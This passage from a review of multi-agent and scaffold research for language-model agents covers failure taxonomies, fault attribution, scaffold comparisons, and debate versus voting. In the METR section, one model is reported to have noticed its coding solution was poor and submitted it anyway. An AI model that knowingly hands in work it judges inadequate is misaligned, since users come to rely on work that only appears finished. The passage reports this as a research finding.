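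Some multi-agent systems fail before the agents exchange anything useful. AgentVerse begins by having a model write a list of agents to recruit in a fixed format, a step that a single agent would not need. When *MASLab* (2025) ran AgentVerse with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, formatting errors caused 57% of the failures on competition maths and 53% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

Errors can spread through shared files as well as messages. In Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, Yan describes Cognition's attempts to build real products with agents whose code was added without review. As of December 2025, this worked for about two weeks, by which point a single button might exist in ten slightly different versions, and changing its colour meant finding them all. Cole Murray, who built an open-source coding agent, adds that agents copy whatever patterns they find, so one person's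 careless code becomes the standard for the codebase.

### Better prompts and different wiring

Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair two of the systems. The first, AG2, solved maths problems with two agents, one of which could run Python. The researchers gave it a clearer prompt with a verification section, and separately reorganised it into a solver, a coder and a verifier, with only the verifier able to end the conversation. For ChatDev, they rewrote the role prompts so that only superiors could end discussions and testers had to look for edge cases. They also changed ChatDev's workflow in a separate version, which repeated the work until the "chief technology officer" agent confirmed that every review comment had been dealt with, or until it reached a set limit.

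| Version | AG2, GPT-4 | AG2, GPT-4o | ChatDev, small programs | ChatDev, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| Better prompts | 89.75% | 89.00% | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| New wiring | 85.50% | 88.83% | 40.6% | 91.5% |

The largest gain, 15.6 points on small programs, amounts to five more tasks out of 32. The extra rounds also use more model calls, and Cemri and colleagues did not give the original system the same budget. On AG2, changing how the agents were connected did no better than changing the prompts, and its small gain with GPT-4 could easily be due to chance. Cemri and colleagues call the improvements insubstantial.

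They conclude that better base models alone will not remove these failures, because system design also matters. Their data clearly support this. With GPT-4o on the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev but more verification failures, as one might expect, since ChatDev has separate phases for testing and review. But the choice of model also had a large effect. In 200 runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT with CodeLlama 7B, o1 assigned 1,381 failure labels, compared with 506 in 200 runs with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder.

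Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, thinks the misalignment failures will be the hardest to fix. A developer can rewrite a role description but can't write a prompt that informs an agent of what its partner doesn't know. This seems right for withheld information, but it is less convincing for the other misalignment failures, since many of them can also occur with a single agent.

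### Newer models

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to runs with three newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect verification was the failure that best distinguished the two groups. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Some of this gap follows from the definition, since passing a wrong answer counts as incorrect verification. Repeated steps were still the most common failure for all three models, though GPT-OSS-120B had 86 cases and Gemini 3 Flash had 36.

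*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds a separate classification from failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds, and reports that this classification helps detect failures early. The sample contains no successful runs, so it can't show how often the same errors occur without making a run fail.

### Finding the agent responsible

To fix a failed run, a developer has to know where it went wrong, which is rarely obvious from the trajectory. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), faulty runs often finish without any error message.

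One way to assign responsibility for a failed run is to find the step whose correction would have made it succeed. More than one step can qualify. In the filing-date example, the answer would have been right if the tool-caller had passed on the original date instead of the date of company B's corrected report, or if a critic had checked the raw search results. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of annotated failures, chooses the earliest such step, which here is the tool-caller's message. Language models are poor at finding this step. The best results on Who&When were 53.5% accuracy for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

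Later work uses the definition more directly. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on two kinds of example. In some, the developers changed one step of a failed run and replayed the rest to see whether it now succeeded. In others, they planted an error in a run, so they knew in advance which step was at fault. A replay can succeed by luck, so one success after a change is weak evidence that the changed step caused the failure.

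*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* also argues that a diagnosis should take account of how the agents are connected, which most methods ignore. These connections determine which agents could have received a bad message. However, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a developer can't yet tell from a system's design which of MAST's 14 failure modes to expect.

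Using a language model as the judge adds uncertainty. In *MAESTRO*, different judge models given the same final response and correct answer disagreed about the cause of the failure.

### The arithmetic of a chain

If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, nothing repairs a failed step, and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability

$$P = p^n.$$

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a ten-step chain succeeds $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of the time and a twenty-step chain 36%. For a ten-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step must succeed about 99% of the time.

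This estimate is too pessimistic if later steps can repair earlier ones. If the system notices and fixes a fraction $r$ of its errors, each step succeeds with probability $p + (1-p)r$, where $p$ is the probability without repair. With $p = 0.95$, ten steps all succeed 78% of the time when $r = 0.5$ and 90% of the time when $r = 0.8$. Real systems do recover from errors. In a small sample of successful ChatDev runs, Cemri and colleagues found that a fifth contained repeated steps and a fifth contained incorrect checks.

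Correlated errors raise the success rate of an unchecked chain above the 60% expected when errors are independent, although they are often cited as a reason that 60% is too optimistic. If steps are 99% reliable on half the tasks and 91% reliable on the other half, the average is still 95%, but ten steps succeed about 65% of the time because failures are concentrated in the hard tasks. Correlation lowers the success rate when a system relies on checkers that miss the same errors. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% of errors get past both, and the ten-step chain succeeds 98% of the time. If both run on the same model and miss the same errors, the second adds nothing and the chain succeeds 90% of the time.

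The formula applies to a single agent too, but dividing the work usually adds steps. The filing-date pipeline made nine model calls, while a reason-act loop could have made two. If each call is correct 95% of the time and no errors are repaired, the pipeline would finish without an error 63% of the time and the loop 90%. The extra calls are worthwhile only if they repair more errors than they introduce. Kim and colleagues found that errors multiplied much less when an orchestrator reviewed the workers' results than when the workers ran independently.

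### Cognition's case against parallel agents

Yan published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* in June 2025. *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) gives its two principles: agents should share their full trajectories, not just messages, and every action carries unstated decisions, which can conflict.

An agent that writes code also makes decisions its instructions don't cover, such as which library to use or how to handle an empty input. A subagent that has seen only its own instructions will make these decisions in its own way. Giving it the main agent's full history helps, but two subagents working at the same time still can't see each other's decisions. Yan therefore recommended that agents work one after another, each reading everything that came before. On long tasks the history outgrows the context window, so Cognition trained a separate model to compress it. Yan made an exception for subagents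 that only read files and report back.

Cosine's *You Should Build Multi-Agents* replies that the Flappy Bird example is a straw man, because a real system has an orchestrator that tracks the whole task and keeps the subagents aligned. Cosine sells such a system. An orchestrator can pass on the decisions it foresaw and compare the results afterwards, but Yan's argument is about decisions nobody foresaw, which the reply doesn't really address.

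Research agents are a better counterexample. Anthropic's account of its research system won over Willison (2025), a programmer who had been sceptical of running several agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* points out that research subagents don't change a shared environment, whereas several copies of Claude Code editing the same project can interfere with each other's work. Much of the dispute therefore came from people thinking of different tasks.

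By April 2026, Cognition (2026) had put a few multi-agent designs into its coding agent, Devin. It kept the rule that only one agent writes, but partly reversed the principle that agents should share context. According to ZenML, Devin's reviewer deliberately sees none of the writer's history, only the changes and whatever else it looks up. This keeps a long history from distracting the reviewer and lets it question instructions that the writer followed. The writer, which has the user's request, then decides which of the reviewer's comments to act on. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per set of changes, and Cognition classes 58% of them as severe. Without figures for a reviewer that shares the history, it's hard to say how much withholding it helps.

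Cognition let Devin agents message each other freely and found the result chaotic, according to Latent Space. In practice, one agent splits the work into fairly isolated pieces, and each piece goes to an agent with its own machine.

### Helpers that never get called

A system configured with several agents can still run as a single agent, because the orchestrator usually starts a subagent through a tool call and may do all the work itself instead.

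Cognition paired SWE-1.5, a fast but weaker model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which SWE-1.5 could consult when a task became difficult. SWE-1.5 was bad at judging when to ask and what to ask about, and its own ability limited the results. One remedy is to tell the weaker model to consult the stronger one at least once per task. Pairs of strong models did better because they mainly had to decide which model suited each subtask.

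If an orchestrator never delegates, an experiment that compares one agent with five is really comparing two prompts for one agent. Experimenters can detect this by counting the subagents that each run started. Jarmak similarly recommends checking whether a verifier ran, and whether it ran on the version of the work that the system went on to use.

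## The same model under different scaffolds

In 2026, several groups kept the model and tasks fixed and changed only the scaffold. Their estimates of the scaffold's effect range from under 1 to 28 percentage points, mostly because they compared different things.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace published the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a favorable comparison afterwards. Five models each attempted 139 GAIA questions three times under three scaffolds. The first was a standard ReAct loop. In the second, a planner, an actor and a rater read one shared conversation. The planner lists the next steps without using tools, and the actor carries them out. The rater then either accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason, and the planner revises the list. The third was the planner-then-executor design, which plans only once.

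The table shows accuracy on the 86 harder questions (Level 2). The main figures leave out runs that ended because of a fault in Anthropic's web tool, and the figures in brackets count those runs as wrong.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% (43%) | 24% (22%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% (62%) | 71% (60%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% (70%) | 82% (66%) |
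| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three roles, a gap of 28 points. The other two Claude models also did better with the three roles. Gemini and GPT-5.5 gained 5.8 and 1.6 points, which could be chance. On the easier Level 1 questions, the three roles gave no model a clear advantage, except Sonnet when the faulty runs are left out.

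The web-tool fault complicates the Claude results. Anthropic's service returned an error code that the evaluation software did not recognise, and 314 of the 6,255 planned runs ended with that fault. All were Claude runs under the two scaffolds with a planner, where it affected about one in six Level 2 runs. The fault occurred after the software had removed earlier web addresses from a crowded context, so it probably affected long, difficult runs more often than easy ones. Excluding those runs therefore overstates the planner scaffolds' performance, while counting them as wrong understates it, because a software defect caused the failures. The gap for Opus probably lies between 14 and 28 points.

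Even that range does not measure the effect of the loop alone, because ReAct also had different tools. Its agent operated a web browser page by page, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Only the two planner scaffolds had the same tools, and the gap between them was about one point for Opus and about three for Sonnet. Haiku did 26 points better with three roles than with a single plan, and Gemini did 11 points worse. For Opus, nearly all of the 28-point difference appeared when Starace replaced both the ReAct loop and its browser, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

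The same problem affects Starace's measurements of agent behaviour. On Level 2, agents made an average of 22.0 tool calls with ReAct, 8.8 with three roles and 6.4 with a single plan. Runs took 151, 115 and 93 seconds respectively. Some of the extra calls may come from the browser, which needs separate calls to open a page and move around in it. When a tool failed during a run, agents still reached a correct answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 57% with three roles and 51% with a single plan. Starace suggests that the rater can catch errors and that a written plan remains usable after a failed step, but did not test either explanation.

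Every model also ran with reasoning off. The original plan was to leave it on, but its cost varied unpredictably in pilot runs. A model may gain more from a separate planning step when it cannot reason at length before acting, so the results may overstate how much a planner helps when reasoning is on.

Starace predicted that the planner-then-executor scaffold would help most on questions that come with a document to read. Only one of ten combinations of model and level supported this, and that result disappeared when the faulty runs were excluded. Just 16 questions had such documents, so the test is weak evidence for or against the prediction. GAIA's validation answers are public, so some models may have seen them in training, and Starace did not run the planned check on GAIA's hidden test questions.

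Costs differed even more than accuracy. Gemini with a single plan was the most accurate combination on Level 2 and also the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. Sonnet with three roles cost $1.20 per correct answer, or $0.97 without the faulty runs. These figures come from token counts rather than bills.

### One component at a time

Swapping a whole scaffold changes many things at once, so in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues built their own ReAct scaffold and changed one part at a time. They tested Nvidia's Nemotron-3 at 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters and the 128-billion-parameter Mistral Medium 3.5. Each model attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 under 22 configurations, giving 176 combinations of model, benchmark and configuration.

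The planning component was a tool for writing and updating a plan. The scaffold asked for a plan at the start and showed the current version to the model at every step, without keeping old copies in the history. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved and the average cost per task, with a context window of 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Full scaffold | Without planning | Shell as the only way to edit and search |
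|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 13.6% ($0.02) | 10.2% ($0.03) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 46.6% ($0.25) | 42.4% ($0.35) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 67.8% ($3.31) | 69.4% ($1.11) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 69.0% ($4.65) | 45.4% ($1.72) |

Planning raised the smallest model's success rate by 11.6 points. Its typical run lengthened from five turns to 40, and the share of runs that ended before it had changed any code fell from 69% to 28%. The plan seems to have kept the model working long enough to attempt a repair, which also explains the higher cost.

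For the two strongest models, planning left accuracy about the same and cut the cost by 30% and 32%. Nemotron-3 550B's typical run fell from 108 turns to 74, mostly because the model spent less time rechecking finished work. By contrast, Szeider found that a to-do list almost tripled the tokens Claude Haiku 4.5 used on easy puzzles. Maintaining a list uses tokens, so it can save tokens overall only when the agent would otherwise have wasted more. On Terminal-Bench, planning cut the cost by 40% for Mistral and about 4% for Nemotron-3 550B.

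The second test removed the tools for reading, searching and editing files and left only a shell. The smallest model lost 15 points on SWE-bench Verified because it kept calling tools the scaffold no longer had. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such calls. The largest Nemotron gained 3.6 points at less than half the cost, since it could combine several operations in one command. Mistral lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified, where a third of its shell-only runs ended without changing a file. It gained 6.7 points on Terminal-Bench, where it already tended to use the shell even when it had the other tools. Removing the tools also removed the automatic check that ran after each edit, so the results reflect the change to the whole interface, not just the number of tools.

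The third component was context management, or what the scaffold does when the history outgrows the window. Fan and colleagues compared five policies:

- do nothing, so that the run ends with an error when the window is full
- replace old tool results with short stubs
- do the same but save the originals, with a tool for reading them back
- have the model summarise older history
- use stubs first and summarise only if the history is still too long, with the originals saved.

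The table shows how many percentage points the four active policies gained, on average, over doing nothing:

| Context window | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 tokens | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96,000 tokens | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128,000 tokens | 2.7 | 2.8 |

With the smallest context window and no context management, 79% of SWE-bench runs overflowed, most of them while the agent was still looking for the relevant code, compared with 9% with the largest window. The 35.7-point gain therefore comes mainly from runs that could continue after they would have overflowed, and a scaffold that already handles overflow has little more to gain. The choice among the four active policies hardly affected accuracy, but combining stubs and summaries was the cheapest on average at every window size.

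Saving the originals made no measurable difference to accuracy, which was 0.4 points lower on average than with stubs alone. In more than half of the settings that offered the tool for reading the originals back, the models never used it. Keeping the full text is a reasonable precaution, but these agents seldom retrieved it when they needed it.

Fan and colleagues ran each setting only once per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain, especially on Terminal-Bench, where one task changes the score by 1.1 points. They also tested planning and the shell only with the largest window and the combined context policy, so the experiment could not show whether a plan helps more when the agent keeps losing its history.

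### Simple and elaborate coding scaffolds

Commercial coding products add much more than a plan and a few tools, and their developers tune them for their own models. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do without help, checked in February 2026 whether this gives them an advantage. METR measures a model's time horizon: roughly, the length of task, judged by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It normally uses one of two general scaffolds. One is ReAct. The other, Triframe, repeats the following cycle for every action:

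1. An advisor proposes a strategy.
2. Several actors, working in parallel, each propose an action.
3. Several raters compare the proposals, and the scaffold carries out only the one they rate highest.

The three-role scaffold in Starace's experiment was inspired by Triframe, but it has one actor and judges answers, while Triframe chooses among possible next actions.

METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with the same model in Triframe. It then used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results to estimate how much they depend on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which shows no clear difference between them. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe probably did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

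The transcripts suggest why the products' extra features didn't help. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, such as saving the changes, though no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, noticed at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Both products are mainly for people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks run unattended.

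The test was limited because METR did not use the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had adapted for Codex, and METR's own software for running the two products was still rough. To check whether Claude Code had run short of tokens, METR raised its budget from 8 million to 32 million, and the estimate barely changed. Time horizon estimates are imprecise, so the finding rules out a large advantage for the products but not a small one.

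Later comparisons on coding tasks also found no consistent advantage for the elaborate scaffolds. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of work on the software that runs AI models, tested two models at maximum effort on 53 tasks, three times per scaffold. With mini-SWE-agent, a small scaffold with only a shell, both models solved 75.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.6% in Codex, and Claude Opus 5 solved 69.8% in Claude Code. These gaps of one and three tasks are weak evidence that the simple scaffold is better, but reasonable evidence that Codex and Claude Code are not much better.

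*Harness or Model?* (2026) compared each vendor's own scaffold with a neutral one on 80 private tasks that the models could not have seen in training. With an extra screening run included, the vendor's scaffold scored 2.9 points lower than the neutral one with one model and 1.9 points higher with the other. The margins of error were wide, from −11.7 to +5.9 points for the first model. With Claude Opus 4.8, the vendor's scaffold did better on some kinds of work and worse on others, so an average could hide real effects.

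*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran seven models on 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Each scaffold was the best for two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh. Averaged over all seven models, the largest difference between any two scaffolds was 1.5 points, which could have been due to chance. A scaffold that a developer found to be best for one model would often not have been best for another.

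### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Some analyses nevertheless conclude that the scaffold matters more than the model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports the accuracy and cost of agents on several benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks have both a specialised scaffold and a general one, in which the model takes every action by writing Python.

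They first converted each accuracy $p$ to its logit,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which counts a gain near 100% as larger than the same gain near 50%. Going from 94% to 95% raises the logit by 0.19, while going from 50% to 51% raises it by 0.04. They then predicted the logit from the cost of the run and the benchmark alone, which explained 52% of the variation after an adjustment for the number of predictors. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model did.

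This result depends on how the analysis separates the effects of models and scaffolds. Better models tend to cost more, so holding cost constant removes part of the difference between models. Most scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, so each scaffold's estimated effect can fit that benchmark closely, while each model has a single estimated effect across all benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the results depend on their choice of general scaffold as the baseline, and that specialised scaffolds may suit their own benchmarks too closely to work elsewhere.

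The differences on the leaderboard can still be very large. In some cases a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites leaderboard figures in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small version of SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent and 34% with the general scaffold. This finding and METR's can both be true, because METR compared scaffolds that both worked well on its tasks, whereas the SWE-bench comparison includes one that handled software repairs badly.

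Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled test with three models that ranked close together on a coding leaderboard. They ran each model on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice with each of three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold did not compress the history, retry failed calls or check the work. The improved scaffold added compression and retries. The full scaffold also had the agent check itself at every step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

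| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

If $B(m,s)$ is the score of model $m$ with scaffold $s$, the effect of scaffolds is the variance of each row and the effect of models is the variance of each column:

$$V_{\text{scaffold}}(m) = \operatorname{Var}_s[B(m,s)], \qquad V_{\text{model}}(s) = \operatorname{Var}_m[B(m,s)].$$

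The average for scaffolds was 18.5, almost eight times the average of 2.4 for models. Switching scaffolds changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models changed the score by at most 5.

Ou and colleagues found the reverse. They paired nine models with five scaffolds on their 150 tasks of sorting records into folders. The models' average scores spanned 27 points out of 100, but no scaffold's average effect reached one point. Applying the formulas above to their scores gives a variance of about 1 for scaffolds and 64 for models.

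Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose similar models and different scaffolds, while Ou and colleagues tested models ranging from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, with five complete, working scaffolds. The ratio of the two variances largely reflects those choices. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this by limiting their claim to long tasks and models of comparable ability.

The tasks also differed in how much a scaffold could help. A coding agent with up to 50 steps has many chances to lose track of its work, repeat a failed command or stop too early, and a scaffold can help with each. Sorting about fifty short files needs only a few simple tools and uses little of the context window. Fan and colleagues found the same effect within one experiment, where the gain from context management fell from 35.7 points to 2.7 when they changed only the size of the window.

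*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 combinations of model and scaffold and offers a more specific explanation for why working systems perform differently. Models started almost all of their repairs themselves, so the result often depended on whether the scaffold reported failures in a form the model could use. The same model could cost several times more in one scaffold than in another, but spending more did not reliably raise the score.

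### When rankings change

A scaffold can help some models more than others, so the ranking of models can depend on the scaffold. In Starace's Level 2 results, GPT-5.5 came first with ReAct, Gemini with a single plan, and Opus 4.7 with three roles if the faulty runs are left out.

Zhang and colleagues checked every pair of models under every pair of scaffolds and found such reversals in six of nine comparisons. Three of the six are weak evidence because they depend on a lead of half a point, which is one run out of 200. Models with such close scores will often swap places by chance, even when the test is repeated with the same scaffold.

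The scaffold sometimes makes a larger difference. In *OS-Bench* (2026), where agents adapt software to a different operating system, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 10 tasks with SWE-agent and 21 with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. OpenHands was also best for Claude Opus 4.8, but Claude Code was best for GPT-5.6 Sol and SWE-agent was best for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A vendor's own scaffold is not always the best one for its model. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 24 tasks in OpenHands and 18 in Anthropic's Claude Code, while three of OpenAI's models did best or tied for best in Claude Code.

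The pattern extends beyond programming. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed banking rules under five scaffolds, with 156 cases for each combination. Averaged over the models, the scaffolds scored between 87.3% and 92.1%. But Qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first when a reviewer checked its work, at 93.6%, and last when it had to search for the bank's policy, at 82.1%. No other model showed so large a swing, and the overall evidence that the scaffolds affected the models differently was only suggestive.

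When one model is much stronger, its lead usually survives. GPT-6.1 Sol came first under all five of Ou and colleagues' scaffolds, while GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, about one point apart on average, changed places in one of the five. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, had agents rebuild a furnished room as a working 3D simulation from a single photograph. They ran three models on 30 tasks in the scaffold from each model's own developer, in Claude Code and in mini-SWE-agent:

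| Model | Developer's scaffold | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.7 | 43.8 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.6 | 27.9 | 25.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 20.2 | 18.0 | 22.4 |

Claude Code raised the scores of GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek and lowered GLM's, but the three models ranked in the same order in every scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.1 in Claude Code, well above all three. Wu and colleagues did not run it in any other scaffold, so its lead is clear only in Claude Code.

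A fair comparison therefore needs several models and several scaffolds on the same tasks, as *When Agents Fail* (2026) also recommends. Zhang and colleagues suggest at least two of each, with the same environment, scoring and stopping rules. The comparison also needs some repeated runs. When Ou and colleagues ran one model and scaffold three times without changing anything, the average score changed by at most 0.4 points, but scores on individual tasks changed by an average of 5.9 points between runs. With only a few dozen tasks, variation of that size can easily be mistaken for an improvement from the scaffold.

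## One agent or several at equal compute

When a team of agents outperforms a single quick answer, the improvement may come from the extra model calls. To measure what communication contributes, an experimenter has to compare the team with a single agent, or with several agents that never see each other's answers, using the same total compute.

### What a debate costs

The best-studied form of communication is multi-agent debate. Several copies of a model first answer a question independently. In each later round, every copy reads the others' latest answers and writes a new one. A vote after the last round decides the final answer.

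Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many independent answers a debate's tokens would pay for. Suppose $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, counting the opening answers as the first round, and every call has a prompt of $c$ tokens and a reply of $\ell$ tokens. The debate makes $KT$ such calls. In each of the $T-1$ later rounds, each of the $K$ agents also reads $K-1$ replies, which adds $(T-1)K(K-1)\ell$ tokens. Dividing the total by $c+\ell$, the cost of one independent answer, gives

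$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c+\ell},$$

where $r$ is the completion share, the part of an answer's tokens that the model writes. With three agents, two rounds and $r = 0.5$, the debate costs as much as $6 + 3 = 9$ independent answers. The fair opponent is therefore a vote over nine answers, even though the debate has three agents and makes six calls. Five agents debating for three rounds cost $15 + 40r$ answers, or 35 at the same completion share.

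Real replies vary in length, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends measuring $r$ from a system's logs. The formula also counts all tokens equally, but providers usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes. An experimenter who matched money instead of tokens would therefore allow the vote fewer answers.

### Debate against a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, used a simpler control, a vote on the agents' five opening answers, which always costs less than the debate that follows. They tested two small models on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, school maths, medical questions and common sense. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

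| System | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote on five opening answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Two rounds, with one agent merging the answers | 65.5 | 60.9 |

In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's reanalysis, scores averaged across the two models were 67.0% for one answer, 74.7% for the vote and 71.5% for the two-round debate.

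The two-round debate beat the vote in six of the 14 pairings of model and benchmark, by at most 2.7 points. Its largest loss was 23 points, on arithmetic with Qwen, where the vote got 99% right. Giving the agents different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist, put debate 1.8 points ahead of the vote on medical questions. On school maths, a team with personas that included a mathematician and a lawyer scored 80.3% after debating and 93.7% when it only voted.

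Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of how agents revise their answers. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. Each time it reads an answer from another agent, it adds one to that answer's weight.

Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale during a debate, meaning that its expected value stays the same from one step to the next, provided that the agent's peers are on average as accurate as it is. Suppose a question has two options, and each of five agents starts with a weight of 3 on the right one and 2 on the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five opening answers are right. If each answer an agent reads adds 1 to the weight of that option, its weights become 6 and 4 on average, and its chance of being right is still 60%.

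Debate can still make the vote less accurate. In this example, a vote on the five opening answers is right 68.3% of the time, but a vote after one round of debate is right 66.7% of the time. Voting works by cancelling errors that differ, and after the debate all five agents have read the same answers, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

The model treats each message only as a vote, so it ignores the possibility that a good argument persuades other agents. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, which suggests that good arguments did not prevail over bad ones often enough to matter.

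Choi and colleagues then tried to steer the debate towards correct answers. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the majority, and in another, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised Qwen's average after two rounds from 73.3% to about 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote. Freezing every correct answer as soon as it appeared raised the average to 82.9% after five rounds, but that requires knowing the correct answers.

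Sajjadi Mohammadabadi checked whether the content of the messages mattered at all, using Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro:

| System | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 40.8% | 1,172 |
| Vote over 16 answers | 58.1% | 13,982 |
| Debate, five copies, three rounds | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| Debate with messages from other questions | 55.0% | 19,144 |

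The last row is a placebo in which each agent read text as long as its peers' messages but about unrelated questions. The system lost only 1.7 points. The differences between the vote and the two debates are within noise, so the results don't show which is best, but the vote used less compute. After the debate, all five copies agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, against 2.4% for five independent answers. A scaffold that treats agreement as a sign of reliability would often accept wrong answers after a debate.

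### Why messages cannot add information

Tran and Kiela argue that a single agent has an advantage in principle. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context available to one agent, including its reasoning so far, and $M$ the messages that agents pass on in a multi-agent system.

1. The agents write their messages from the context, perhaps with some randomness, so $M = g(C)$. The messages can depend on the correct answer only through $C$.
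2. Mutual information, written $I(Y;X)$, measures how much knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, states that processing a source cannot add information to it. Therefore $I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$.
3. Take any reader that answers from the messages. A reader with the full context could write the same messages itself and then follow the same rule, so it would be right equally often.
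4. The best reader of the context can do this or something better. Its lowest possible error rate is therefore no higher than that of the best reader of the messages: $P_e(C) \leq P_e(M)$.

In the filing-date example, anyone with the full list of filings can write the tool-caller's summary, but nobody can rebuild the list from the summary alone.

The proof assumes that agents make the best possible use of what they read, but a language model can overlook a fact in the middle of a long document or follow a misleading passage. Tran and Kiela write $\tilde{C}$ for the damaged version of the context that a model in effect works from. The theorem implies that the messages $M$ are no more useful than the full context $C$, but a good set of messages can be more useful than $\tilde{C}$ if the damage is bad enough.

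The argument also assumes that the agents add no information from outside $C$. If a subagent runs a search, its message may include a fact that was not in $C$. A single agent could run the same search, and the argument would then apply to its enlarged context, but only while the results fit in the context window.

Finally, the theorem does not cover how well a system uses a limited number of tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that a real model can improve by thinking longer about a context it already has, and that debate is one way to do this. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a single agent performs better than several at equal compute.

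Agents that hold different evidence can gain information by communicating, but only if they share that evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a choice among four candidates on ten criteria. All five agents saw the same four criteria, which favoured a wrong candidate. The other six together favoured the right one, and each agent saw two of them. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 92.5% of the time in a single call with all ten criteria. Five copies with the criteria divided among them chose correctly 18.2% of the time after a debate, below the 25% expected from guessing. Every agent mentioned both of its additional criteria in only 6% of cases. This is one small model on an artificial task, but dividing evidence that one agent could have read in full clearly reduced accuracy here.

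### Equal thinking budgets

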